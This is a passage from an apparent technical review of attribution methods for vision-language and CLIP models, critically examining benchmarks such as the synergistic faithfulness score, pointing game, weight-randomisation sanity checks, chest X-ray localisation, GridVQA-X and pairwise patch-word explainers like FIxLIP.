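| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.099 | 0.13 | 0.026 |
| Input times gradient | 0.090 | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.12 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
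| TAM | 0.081 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| Random | 0.073 | 0.10 | |

The leads in the last column come from a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that separates the effect of the explainer from other influences on the score:

$$F_{\text{syn}} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{explainer}} + u_{\text{question}} + v_{\text{model}} + w_{\text{dataset}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the level of the random control and $\beta_{\text{explainer}}$ is what an explainer adds to it. The terms $u$, $v$ and $w$ allow some questions, models and datasets to have higher scores than others, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The adjustment is reasonable because every explainer is tested on the same questions, but it hardly changed the estimates. As expected with shared questions, each lead equals the difference between the two plain averages.

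AttnLRP's lead over the random control is about a quarter of the standard deviation. The standard deviations mostly reflect differences between questions, which all explainers share, so they don't imply that the lead is due to chance. With thousands of questions, the standard errors for single datasets are only 0.001 to 0.002, and AttnLRP's p-values are below 0.001. But a lead this small is of very little help in deciding which explainer to trust on a particular question, and the 0.001 difference between AttnLRP and rollout is too small to justify choosing one over the other.

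The regression also assumes that an explainer adds the same amount in every model, but the amounts differ widely. Rollout beat the random control by 0.051 to 0.077 in InternVL, depending on the dataset, but by only 0.014 to 0.026 in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.003 to 0.010 in Qwen2.5-VL. In Qwen2.5-VL, integrated gradients scored higher than rollout on two of the three datasets. Much of the attention-based methods' overall lead therefore comes from InternVL. The version used is unclear, because the paper's main text names InternVL-3.5-2B but its list of downloaded models names InternVL2-2B. The small p-values apply to the questions in the benchmark and are weak evidence that the lead would hold in a fourth model.

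The ranking of the methods also changes between datasets. Gradient-weighted rollout came first on CVBench and MMStar, but on RePOPE it scored 0.081, lower than all three gradient methods.

Integrated gradients used only five steps along its path, far fewer than usual. AttnLRP ran without the noise-reducing γ-rule in the image encoder, because the rule caused numerical errors. Either change could have worsened that explainer's results by more than the gaps between neighbouring rows of the table.

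Ky and colleagues present the results as evidence that attention-based methods are better. But only one of their three attention-based methods, rollout, works without gradients, and it outperforms input times gradient by just 0.011. Rollout also gives the same map for "yes" and "no", but the score doesn't measure whether a map changes with the answer.

The image scores don't support their explanation for the poor results of TAM and LLaVA-CAM, which is that both favour whatever is visually prominent, and that this helps them in image tests but hurts them when text counts as well. In LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE, TAM scored −0.076 and LLaVA-CAM −0.133, both below the random control's 0.003, while rollout scored 0.141. In InternVL, TAM and LLaVA-CAM also scored below the random control on RePOPE and CVBench. Gu and colleagues' results for LLaVA-CAM are consistent with these scores. A simpler reading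 is that both methods' image rankings were poor in these tests. The cause could be a prominent object that the model didn't need, or an error in adapting the explainers to new models.

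## Checking explanations against a known or marked answer

Removal tests, including the synergistic faithfulness score, run the model on altered inputs. Other tests leave the input unchanged and compare the attribution map with an answer fixed in advance. That answer can be a box that a person drew around an object, a record of where people looked, or the known behaviour of a model that researchers trained to rely on particular evidence.

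### Boxes, masks and gaze

The simplest comparison is the pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced. A researcher finds the highest-scoring pixel in the map for a category such as "sink". It counts as a hit if it lies on a sink and as a miss otherwise:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The final score is the average over categories. In the original experiments, a point up to 15 pixels outside the object also counted as correct, to make the comparison fair to coarse maps.

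Objects are often in the middle of a photograph, so a pointing score is hard to interpret without a baseline score from always pointing at the centre of the same images. This baseline ignores the model, but it scored 69.5% on the VOC07 photographs and 27.7% on the more crowded COCO photographs. For one convolutional network on VOC07, plain gradients scored 78.6%, and an early version of LRP scored 68.1%, slightly below the baseline. On a subset of images with small objects and at least one other category, the baseline score fell to 42.6% on VOC07 and 19.4% on COCO.

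The treatment of ties can favour attention maps over gradient maps. An attention map on a 14-by-14 grid of patches gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so in a 224-by-224-pixel image, at least 256 pixels tie for the maximum. A pixel-level gradient map usually has a single maximum. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), the Quantus library counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object. Drawing one tied pixel at random instead removed most of the advantage of two explainers that score whole segments of the image. Averaging every map over the same grid also narrowed the gaps between the leading explainers.

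The pointing game ignores everything except the maximum. Overlap measures use more of the map. One option is to turn the map into a region with a threshold and compute its intersection over union (IoU) with the marked object, the overlap measure from the DETR test (shared area divided by combined area). Another is relevance mass accuracy, which *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* introduced. It needs no threshold and measures the share of the map's total score that falls inside the mask $M$. With $s_p$ as the score of pixel $p$, the version in *GridVQA-X* is

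$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} |s_p|}{\sum_{p} |s_p|}$$

IoU penalises a map for covering only part of an object, even if the model needed only that part. Relevance mass avoids this problem but rewards large masks. If all $N$ pixels in an image have the same score $c$, the relevance mass is $|M|c / Nc = |M|/N$, the mask's share of the image. A map with no information therefore scores 0.30 when the object fills 30% of the image. Highlighting the whole image also gives an IoU of 0.30.

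In a gaze comparison, the reference is a record of where people looked while they answered the same question, which researchers can correlate with the attribution map. Gaze usefully changes with the question, but the record includes where people searched as well as where they found evidence. A person who answers "no" to "Is there a tennis racket?" may look over the whole court without seeing any specific evidence. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) warns that human annotations may not match a model's reasoning, citing a 2017 comparison of human and network attention in VQA.

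All these comparisons measure plausibility, so a faithful map would score badly if the model inferred the racket from the court. The 2016 pointing experiments include a likely example. The map for "sink" peaked on a faucet, which the paper lists as a failure and explains by noting that faucets and sinks often appear together. But if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map was faithful. The pointing game also supplies the right category, so it doesn't test whether the network would have recognised the object on its own.

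*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) suggests pairing the pointing game with a test that alters the highlighted regions. If a map misses the object but altering its highest-scoring regions changes the model's output, the model may have learned an effective cue that people would not expect. The alteration test has the same weaknesses as any removal test.

Researchers can also control the images so that a model can't rely on context to answer. *CLEVR-XAI* uses 10,000 computer-generated scenes with three to ten geometric objects at random positions on a plain grey surface. Its 39,761 simple questions each depend on a single object. Another 100,000 questions involve counting, comparisons or spatial relations, and can depend on several objects. Because the background contains no information, relevance assigned outside the objects is probably an error. However,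 a model can still answer a complex question without using all the relevant objects, and *GridVQA-X* criticises the benchmark because nobody knows how its model reached its answers.

### Chest X-rays with a tested region

Xiong and colleagues used natural medical images and checked whether the model's answer depended on the region experts had marked. They took 6,170 questions from three collections of chest X-rays with expert-drawn boxes around findings. Each question has the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" and concerns a marked finding, so the correct answer is always "yes". They tested six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters: two versions each of Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and the medically trained MedGemma.

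For each model, a question had to pass three checks:

1. The model answers it correctly.
2. The answer flips after RadEdit, an image editor for X-rays, repaints the marked region without the finding.
3. The answer stays the same after RadEdit repaints everything outside the marked region, once without the finding and once without any abnormality.

This left 1,880 cases for direct answers and 2,060 for answers with step-by-step reasoning, where a case is one question for one model. The direct cases are about 5% of all question-model pairs, and about 10% of those where the model answered correctly.

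The other 90% of correct answers did not all come from shortcuts. RadEdit may have left traces of a finding, or there may have been enough evidence both inside and outside the box. Some models may also tend to answer "yes". On the ImaGenome collection, Gemma 3-4B answered 85% of the questions correctly, but only 3% passed all three checks. MedGemma-4B answered 58% correctly, and 20% passed.

In the cases that remain, a map that misses the box entirely is very likely wrong, because changing the box's contents changed the answer and repainting everything else did not. A map that highlights other regions as well as the box may be right, since those regions can raise the probability of "yes" without deciding the answer. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the marked region may not be the only evidence.

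They compared eleven existing explainers with their own method, MedFocus. Two of the eleven prompt the model to locate the evidence itself, one by giving the coordinates of a box and the other by naming a region, which the segmentation model MedSAM then outlines. RISE, used here as an explainer, compares the model's outputs under random masks. Precision, in the last column, is the share of the highlighted area inside the marked boxes. All scores are percentages for direct answers.

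| Explainer | IoU, ImaGenome | IoU, VinDR-CXR | IoU, PadChest-GR | Precision, ImaGenome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from one head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 | 48.2 |
| Rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 12.7 |
| LRP | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 22.6 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 39.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 | 44.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5 | 7.4 | 18.3 | 44.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 46.4 |
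| Asking for a box | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| Asking for a region, with MedSAM | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 | 46.6 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 | 60.3 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 50.4 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 64.7 |

Gradient-weighted attention had the highest IoU of the eleven methods on two collections, but it probably located very little. It covered 99.9% to 100% of the marked area in every collection, and its IoU almost equalled its precision, as would happen if it highlighted the entire image.

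The procedure for choosing layers may have caused this. Xiong and colleagues picked one layer per model based on its IoU on 144 separate questions, and a layer that highlights everything can get a higher IoU than one that highlights a small area in roughly the right place. The result is therefore weak evidence about the full 2021 method, which combines all layers.

The conversion from maps to boxes also limited the scores that the more focused explainers could reach. It kept the top tenth of the nonzero scores and drew boxes around the connected groups of pixels that remained. If the marked region fills 39% of an image, a highlighted area of 10% has an IoU of at most 0.26, even when it lies completely inside that region. The ImaGenome average is about 39% if gradient-weighted attention did highlight everything.

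Xiong and colleagues addressed this by tuning the threshold for three explainers. Across all three collections, IoU rose from 14.0% to 25.3% for single-head attention, from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients, and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. These tuned scores are about the same as the 26.3% average on the same cases for gradient-weighted attention, which highlights nearly everything. The tuned explainers had better precision, at 31% to 38% compared with 26%, so their maps contained some information about location. The gap between single-head attention and integrated gradients was small and gives little reason to prefer either.

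Rollout did worse than chance. A region placed at random would have a precision close to the marked region's share of the image, which is around 39% on ImaGenome, but rollout reached 12.7%. It also scored far below the marked region's share on the other two collections. Its brightest areas seem to have systematically fallen outside the findings. Attention sinks on plain background or rollout's tendency to favour early tokens could explain this.

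MedFocus divides the chest into eleven anatomical regions, blacks out each one and some pairs, and selects the region or pair that most lowers the probability of the model's output. The models' answers depended on these selections. Blacking out the selection reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, compared with 0.57 for a region of the same size elsewhere.

However, the list of regions comes from ImaGenome, and MedFocus selected each lung in about three quarters of the ImaGenome cases. A fixed box around both lungs might also score well on ImaGenome, and including it as a control would show how much of MedFocus's lead comes from testing each region. On VinDR-CXR, where the marked regions are much smaller, MedFocus was only slightly ahead of occlusion.

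Many of the explainers did worse on step-by-step answers. The IoU of Grad-CAM++ on ImaGenome fell from 30.5% to 23.7%, while MedFocus stayed close to its earlier score, at 53.0%. All these results cover only correct "yes" answers about chest X-rays, and the maps cover only the image, so they don't show which words in the question mattered.

### Scrambling the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a check that needs no marked answer. A researcher replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the model learned. For example, the gradient of the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. An outline of the objects in a photograph would fail the check because it doesn't depend on the weights.

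A researcher can run this check by randomising the whole network at once, randomising it cumulatively layer by layer, or randomising one layer and keeping the others intact. A related check trains a second model on the same images with shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of the maps with rank correlation and two measures of image structure. According to the summary in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that some explainers, including guided backpropagation and a version of Grad-CAM that builds on it, did not depend on the model's parameters. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

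Failing this check is a serious problem for an explainer, but passing it is only weak evidence that the maps are meaningful. An explainer that generated random scores from the model's weights would pass, although its maps would be useless. Noise in real gradient maps can also let a method pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. Two noisy maps will hardly correlate, so a low correlation between the original map and the one from random weights does not prove that the original contained anything meaningful. The paper also cautions that the result may depend on how the researcher generates the random weights.

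*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result also depends on the images. In a picture with one object on a plain background, an explainer may highlight the object for both a trained network and a random one, because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore used images with several objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this modified check, and the paper found no reason in this kind of test to prefer plain gradients.

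*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the check from classifiers to object detectors. In a vision-language model, the result would depend on which layers the researcher scrambles, because attention maps would change only if those layers produce them or feed into the layers that do. If the researcher scrambles only the final layer, which chooses the output words, the attention weights for a fixed answer stay the same. Raw attention and rollout would therefore fail the check, while gradients and gradient-weighted attention would change. Likewise, scrambling CLIP's text encoder changes the gradient of the similarity score but not the attention in the image encoder. Researchers who claim that an attention-based explainer passed the check therefore need to specify which layers they scrambled.

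### One model that uses spatial relations and one that does not

A scrambled model has learned nothing, so telling it apart from a trained one is an easy test. *GridVQA-X*, from June 2026, compares two trained models that reach their answers in different ways. Its images are sparse or dense grids of coloured shapes, and its questions include "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The red squares to the left are the targets, and the blue circle is the anchor. Questions have up to three anchors and ask for a count or a yes-or-no answer.

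The benchmark has two datasets. In the spatial dataset, some red squares are on the wrong side of the blue circle, so the model has to use the spatial relation. In the shortcut dataset, no red squares are on the wrong side, so a model can ignore the words "left of the blue circle" and count all the red squares.

The researchers trained a copy of MDETR, a transformer that detects objects named in a text, on each dataset. The shortcut model was 100% accurate on its own data but only 49% accurate on the spatial dataset. On sparse grids, its accuracy fell to 8% for counting questions with two anchors that specified both colour and shape. It still scored 100% on questions without spatial relations, such as "Is there any red circle?" The spatial model scored 98% to 100% on every type of question in the spatial dataset. The main strength of the design is that the two models clearly do different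 things.

Three of the tested methods produce maps:

- DIME separates the contributions of each modality from their interaction and explains them separately.
- MultiViz is a four-stage toolkit for inspecting multimodal models, and the benchmark uses its gradient-based map.
- MultiSHAP computes Shapley interaction values for pairs of image patches and words.

The other two give a single number for the interaction between image and text:

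- EMAP replaces the model's predictions with the closest ones that simply add an image part and a text part, and measures what is lost.
- InterSHAP uses Shapley interactions between whole modalities.

The researchers compared each map with a mask of the targets and anchors. MultiViz had a relevance mass of about 0.44 for both models. MultiSHAP scored 0.616 for the spatial model and 0.689 for the shortcut model. The researchers conclude that MultiViz cannot distinguish between the models and that MultiSHAP is structurally biased toward the shortcut.

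These figures appear to describe only the sparse grids. Averaging the published scores over all 19 question types gives nearly the same values for sparse grids and different ones for dense grids:

| Method | Sparse, spatial model | Sparse, shortcut model | Dense, spatial model | Dense, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIME | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| MultiSHAP | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
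| MultiViz | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The equal averages for MultiViz also hide differences between question types, so calling it "blind" is too strong. On sparse grids, its relevance mass for counting questions without a spatial relation was 0.47 for the spatial model and 0.37 for the shortcut model. For counting questions with two anchors that specified both colour and shape, it was 0.48 for the spatial model and 0.58 for the shortcut model.

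A larger problem is that these scores come from different images, since each model saw its own dataset. In the shortcut dataset, the red squares that the shortcut model counts are also the true targets, so a faithful map for that model should highlight them and get a high relevance mass. In the spatial dataset, a map that highlights all red squares loses points for those on the wrong side. The researchers observed that MultiSHAP highlights these distractors. MultiSHAP could therefore score higher on the shortcut dataset because of the images, even if it does not favor shortcut models.

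A better comparison would use the same spatial images for both models and score the anchors separately. The blue circle should matter only to the spatial model. The researchers describe running the shortcut model on spatial images, but their detailed score tables cover each model only on its own dataset.

They also call any relevance on distractors verifiably unfaithful, arguing that changing a distractor can't change the answer. That holds only if the object remains a distractor. For example, moving a red square from the right of the circle to the left adds one to the count. A model that counts correctly has to use the square's position, so a faithful map may give the square some relevance.

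The text and tables of *GridVQA-X* do not report the chance level for relevance mass, which would be the masked share of each grid. Without it, readers cannot tell whether 0.44 is good. The chance level probably varies a lot, because counting questions usually have more targets than yes-or-no questions, and dense grids can hold more targets than sparse ones. For counting questions without a spatial relation, DIME's relevance mass rose from 0.27 on sparse grids to 0.41 on dense ones, while its IoU hardly changed. The paper attributes this rise to larger masks.

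The ranking of MultiViz and DIME depends on the overlap measure. MultiViz has a higher relevance mass than DIME but a lower IoU, about 0.05 compared with about 0.20. MultiViz's maps consist of scattered specks, many of which fall on the right objects without covering them.

The criticism of EMAP and InterSHAP is weaker still. EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interactions between image and text, and the researchers call this result a hallucination. But counting the red squares requires both the words "red squares" and the picture, so the shortcut depends on an interaction too. EMAP measures how much the modalities interact, not whether the model used the spatial relation.

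The researchers also expected both measures to rise with the number of anchors. But for the spatial model on counting questions that specified both colour and shape, EMAP's score fell from 0.821 with one anchor to 0.673 with three, and InterSHAP's fell from 0.921 to 0.629. However, a more complex question does not necessarily make a larger share of the prediction depend on interaction. On sparse grids, the answer to the three-anchor version of these questions was "1" in 37% of cases, so a model can make a good guess from the wording alone.

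*GridVQA-X* does not settle whether attention or gradients give better maps. It used one architecture and synthetic grids, and MultiViz was the only gradient-based method it tested. It did not test rollout, Grad-CAM or AttnLRP. Current vision-language models would need training on the task before the test could be applied to them. On sparse grids, Qwen3-VL-30B correctly answered only 20% of the one-anchor counting questions that specified both colour and shape, and LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered 22%.

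## Models that match images with text

CLIP and similar models encode image and text separately and compare them only in the final similarity score.

### Where the caption enters

Let $g(a)$ be the vector for image $a$ and $h(b)$ the vector for caption $b$, both scaled to length 1. The target score is their dot product:

$$s(a,b) = g(a)\cdot h(b) = \sum_k g_k(a)\,h_k(b)$$

The image encoder's attention weights $A$ depend only on $a$. Raw attention and rollout therefore give the same image map for "a dog" and "a car". The gradient of the score with respect to one of those weights does depend on the caption:

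$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ij}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial g_k(a)}{\partial A_{ij}}\,h_k(b)$$

Suppose a patch adds (0.3, −0.1) to the image vector, and the text vectors are (1, 0) for "a dog" and (0, 1) for "a car". If we ignore the rescaling to length 1, the patch raises the score for "a dog" by 0.3 and lowers the score for "a car" by 0.1. Its attention weight is the same for both texts. Likewise, the text encoder's attention weights do not change with the image.

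### Gradient-weighted maps for CLIP

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, work mainly with the last attention layer of the image encoder, where the class token collects information from the patches. Let $v_i$ be the value vector of patch $i$ and $o$ the attention output for the class token. The patch's score is

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Big), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}$$

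If $\lambda_i$ were the ordinary attention weight, $H_i$ would be the positive part of attention times gradient, which is the basis of Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method. But Zhao and colleagues found CLIP's attention weights so sparse that the result looked like raw attention. They therefore skip the softmax and rescale the query-key scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. For three patches with scores of 10, 5 and 0, the softmax gives weights of 0.993, 0.007 and almost 0, while the rescaling gives 1, 0.5 and 0.

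The looser weights produce fuller maps, but the middle patch now counts half as much as the first, even though it received less than 1% of the attention. Grad-ECLIP also runs this layer with one attention head instead of the original model's several. With the original heads, the maps also highlighted some of the object's surroundings. The single-head map looks cleaner, but it comes from a slightly altered model and may leave out context that the original used.

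Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, leave out the attention weight and keep only the positive gradients. For each layer $l$ they average over $H$ heads and $N$ tokens:

$$E^{(l)}_j = \frac{1}{HN}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial s^{(l)}}{\partial A^{(l,h)}_{ij}}\Big)$$

The final map averages over all layers. The score $s^{(l)}$ compares the text vector with the average token at layer $l$, so most of the map explains similarities that CLIP never computes.

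This difference may explain why the two papers disagree about which layers to use. Bousselham and colleagues argue that intermediate layers improve the map. In Grad-ECLIP, which always starts from the final score, adding earlier layers of the image encoder made the maps worse on a removal test. For the text encoder, using the last eight layers worked best.

### How the single maps compare

Zhao and colleagues tested image maps on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. CLIP classified each photograph by comparing it with 1,000 class names. They deleted or inserted 0.5% of the pixels at a time for 100 steps and averaged the accuracy. They also measured localisation on 12,419 photographs with outlined objects. MaskCLIP and CLIPSurgery compare the text vector with a vector for each patch and use no gradients. M2IB uses optimisation to find compressed versions of the image and text features.

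| Explainer | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 0.122 | 0.001 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 | 0.138 | 0.011 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | 0.185 | 0.125 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 | 0.264 | 0.147 |
| 2021 method | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 0.471 | 0.089 |
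| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.404 | 0.248 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 0.576 | 0.347 |
| Grad-ECLIP with $\lambda_i = 1$ | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 | 0.836 | 0.331 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.890 | 0.287 |

Grad-ECLIP keeps most of its lead on ImageNet without the looser attention weights, so most of that lead comes from the gradients and value vectors. The weights mattered more when CLIP retrieved COCO photographs from their captions. In that test, the difference between the insertion and deletion scores was 0.033 with the weights and 0.001 without them, compared with 0.010 for MaskCLIP.

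Raw attention and rollout scored below zero, but a random pixel order probably would too. The test stops after half the pixels, so deletion always leaves at least half the image and insertion never shows more than half. The comparison has no random control, so the negative values do not show that either method did worse than chance.

These maps explain the similarity to the correct class name, which gives caption-specific explainers information that CLIP may have missed. When the maps explained the predicted class instead, Grad-ECLIP's difference fell to 0.113 and the 2021 method's to −0.007, but Grad-ECLIP still came first. CLIPSurgery's maps overlapped most with the outlined objects, so the best method depends on whether the test measures how well a map covers the object or how well it ranks the object's pixels.

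Grad-ECLIP was also the best at ranking words. When Zhao and colleagues deleted or inserted up to five caption words, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.030 for retrieving images and 0.077 for retrieving captions. The 2021 method scored 0.006 and 0.022, and raw attention scored −0.278 and −0.459.

LeGrad's main results are on localisation. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs, it averaged an IoU of 58.7%, compared with 47.5% for the 2021 method and 43.8% for raw attention. On OpenImagesV7, where the objects are far more varied, it scored 48.4% with the same CLIP-type model. TextSpan, which sums the contributions of image features in the direction of the text vector, came second with 9.4%.

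Part of that fivefold gap probably comes from the threshold. Bousselham and colleagues rescaled each map from 0 to 1 and counted everything above 0.5 as the object. If one attention sink is far brighter than the rest of the map, almost nothing else passes the threshold, which may explain why raw attention scored only 0.9%. The large advantage in localisation did not carry over to their removal test of faithfulness. LeGrad and TextSpan were about equal when the highest-ranked regions were removed first, and LeGrad was slightly better when the lowest-ranked were removed first.

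Imran and Lee (2025), in *Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models*, add relationships between image regions to Grad-ECLIP. They claim a 17.2% lower deletion score and a 21.5% higher insertion score. But in their ImageNet table, with the correct class name, deletion improved by only about 5%, from 0.2464 to 0.2346, and insertion got slightly worse, from 0.3838 to 0.3825.

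Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people which of two captions CLIP would score higher for an image. They were right 67.6% of the time without Grad-ECLIP maps and 80.0% with them. This is weak evidence that the maps helped. Everyone answered the questions without maps first, so practice could account for some of the gain, and the reported p-value of 0.032 corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

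### Scoring pairs of patches and words

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a car, and the caption mentions both. The table gives the contribution of each word-patch pair in two imaginary models:

| Word | Model 1, dog patch | Model 1, car patch | Model 2, dog patch | Model 2, car patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "car" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The two models have identical image maps and word scores, because each patch and each word has a total of 0.2 in both. But the second model matches each word with the wrong object, which only the pairwise scores show.

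Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, derive such scores by extending integrated gradients. They start from a black image $r_a$ and a row of padding tokens $r_b$, and take the kind of four-term difference used in the synergistic faithfulness score:

$$s(a,b) - s(r_a,b) - s(a,r_b) + s(r_a,r_b)$$

They write this difference as a double integral of the score's second derivative, with one path from $r_a$ to $a$ and another from $r_b$ to $b$. Because neither encoder sees the other's input, the integral splits into a product of two simpler ones. For image feature $i$ and text feature $j$, the contribution is

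$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i\,\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)\,(b-r_b)_j$$

Here $J^a_{ki}$ is the average rate at which entry $k$ of the image vector changes with feature $i$ along the path, and $J^b_{kj}$ is the same for the text. Summing over the features within each patch and each word gives one signed number for each patch-word pair. These numbers add up to the four-term difference, apart from numerical integration error. They add up to the similarity only if the black image and the padding tokens have similarities close to zero.

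Moeller and colleagues compared these scores with marked objects in captioned photographs. CLIP models often linked words to the right regions and penalised mismatches, but this ability varied widely between object classes. Some errors linked a word to an object that commonly appears alongside the one it names, and these links may accurately reflect shortcuts that the models use.

FIxLIP, from Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, needs no gradients. It masks random sets of patches and words, records the similarity $\nu(M)$ with only the tokens in $M$ visible, and fits

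$$\nu(M) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

by least squares. Each token stays visible with probability $p$, so a higher $p$ keeps the inputs closer to the original. The pairs can also consist of two patches or two words. FIxLIP measures the same kind of interaction as the Shapley interaction index but weights the masks differently.

The earlier toy models show what the pair scores add. For $uv$, which needs both inputs, FIxLIP gives each input 0 and the pair 1. For $\min(1,u+v)$, where either input is enough, it gives each input 1 and the pair −1. A user can convert these scores to an ordinary map by giving token $i$ the score $e_i + p\sum_j e_{ij}$. With $p = 0.5$, each input gets 0.5 in both models, so the two maps are identical.

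An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs of patches and tokens, so the fit needs many masks. CLIP's separate encoders make this practical. Encoding 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions takes 2,000 encoder runs but yields a million similarities, because each masked image can be compared with each masked caption. Baniecki and colleagues used about two million similarities per explanation. For large inputs, they suggest keeping only the 72 patches and text tokens with the strongest individual scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This could drop a patch that supports one word and counts against another, because its individual score may be close to zero.

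The explainers were tested on 500 inputs, each combining four ImageNet photographs with a caption that named one to four of the objects. A pair score should be positive for a word and the object it names, and negative for every other pair. An explainer's overall score is the share of the total absolute value of its pair scores that comes from pairs with the correct sign.

| Explainer | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
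|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Second-order attributions | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the random baseline, which is the score of an evenly spread positive map, but a map with random signs would score 0.5. The pairwise explainers beat both scores.

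The test's design accounts for most of the single maps' decline. If all words share one positive map that covers four objects equally, only a quarter of the map can lie on the right object for each word. A user could instead run Grad-ECLIP separately on each object's name, and Zhao and colleagues show that it produces different maps for different words. But this explains how similar the image is to "dog" alone, not the role of "dog" in the full caption, where the text encoder has mixed it with the other words.

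The second-order attributions did best with several objects but did poorly on a removal test with 1,000 COCO inputs, where FIxLIP outperformed the other explainers. Baniecki and colleagues suspect that the second-order attributions did poorly because they omit the effects of single tokens and of pairs within one modality. FIxLIP also has an advantage on removal tests because they use masked inputs like those used to fit it. Consistent with this, its results were better early in deletion with $p = 0.7$ and better late in deletion with $p = 0.3$.

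*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) improved FIxLIP's removal scores on COCO for two sizes of CLIP by estimating the same pairs differently. So some of FIxLIP's error comes from how it estimates the pairs rather than from its limit to pairs. The fastest version of the new method took about as long as the original.

An example from Baniecki and colleagues shows how pairwise scores can help a developer. For one photograph, the strongest link was between the text token "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". CLIP had apparently matched the spelling. Separate maps for the text and image would highlight the token and the patch but wouldn't show the link between them.

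### Rankings across model families

The workshop comparison by Kowsar and colleagues shows how far a ranking carries over between a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and CLIP's image encoder. These are some of the overall ranks across ImageNet and the medical datasets:

| Explainer | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Plain gradients | 2 | 7 | 6 |
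| Occlusion | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, random directions | 11 | 12 | 12 |

A different explainer ranks first for each model. Across all eleven explainers, the Spearman correlation between rankings is 0.35 for ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, 0.42 for ViT-Base and CLIP, and 0.58 for ResNet-50 and CLIP. With so few explainers, none of these correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level. An explainer's rank in one model family is therefore a poor predictor of its rank in another, although occlusion and Grad-CAM did reasonably well in all three.

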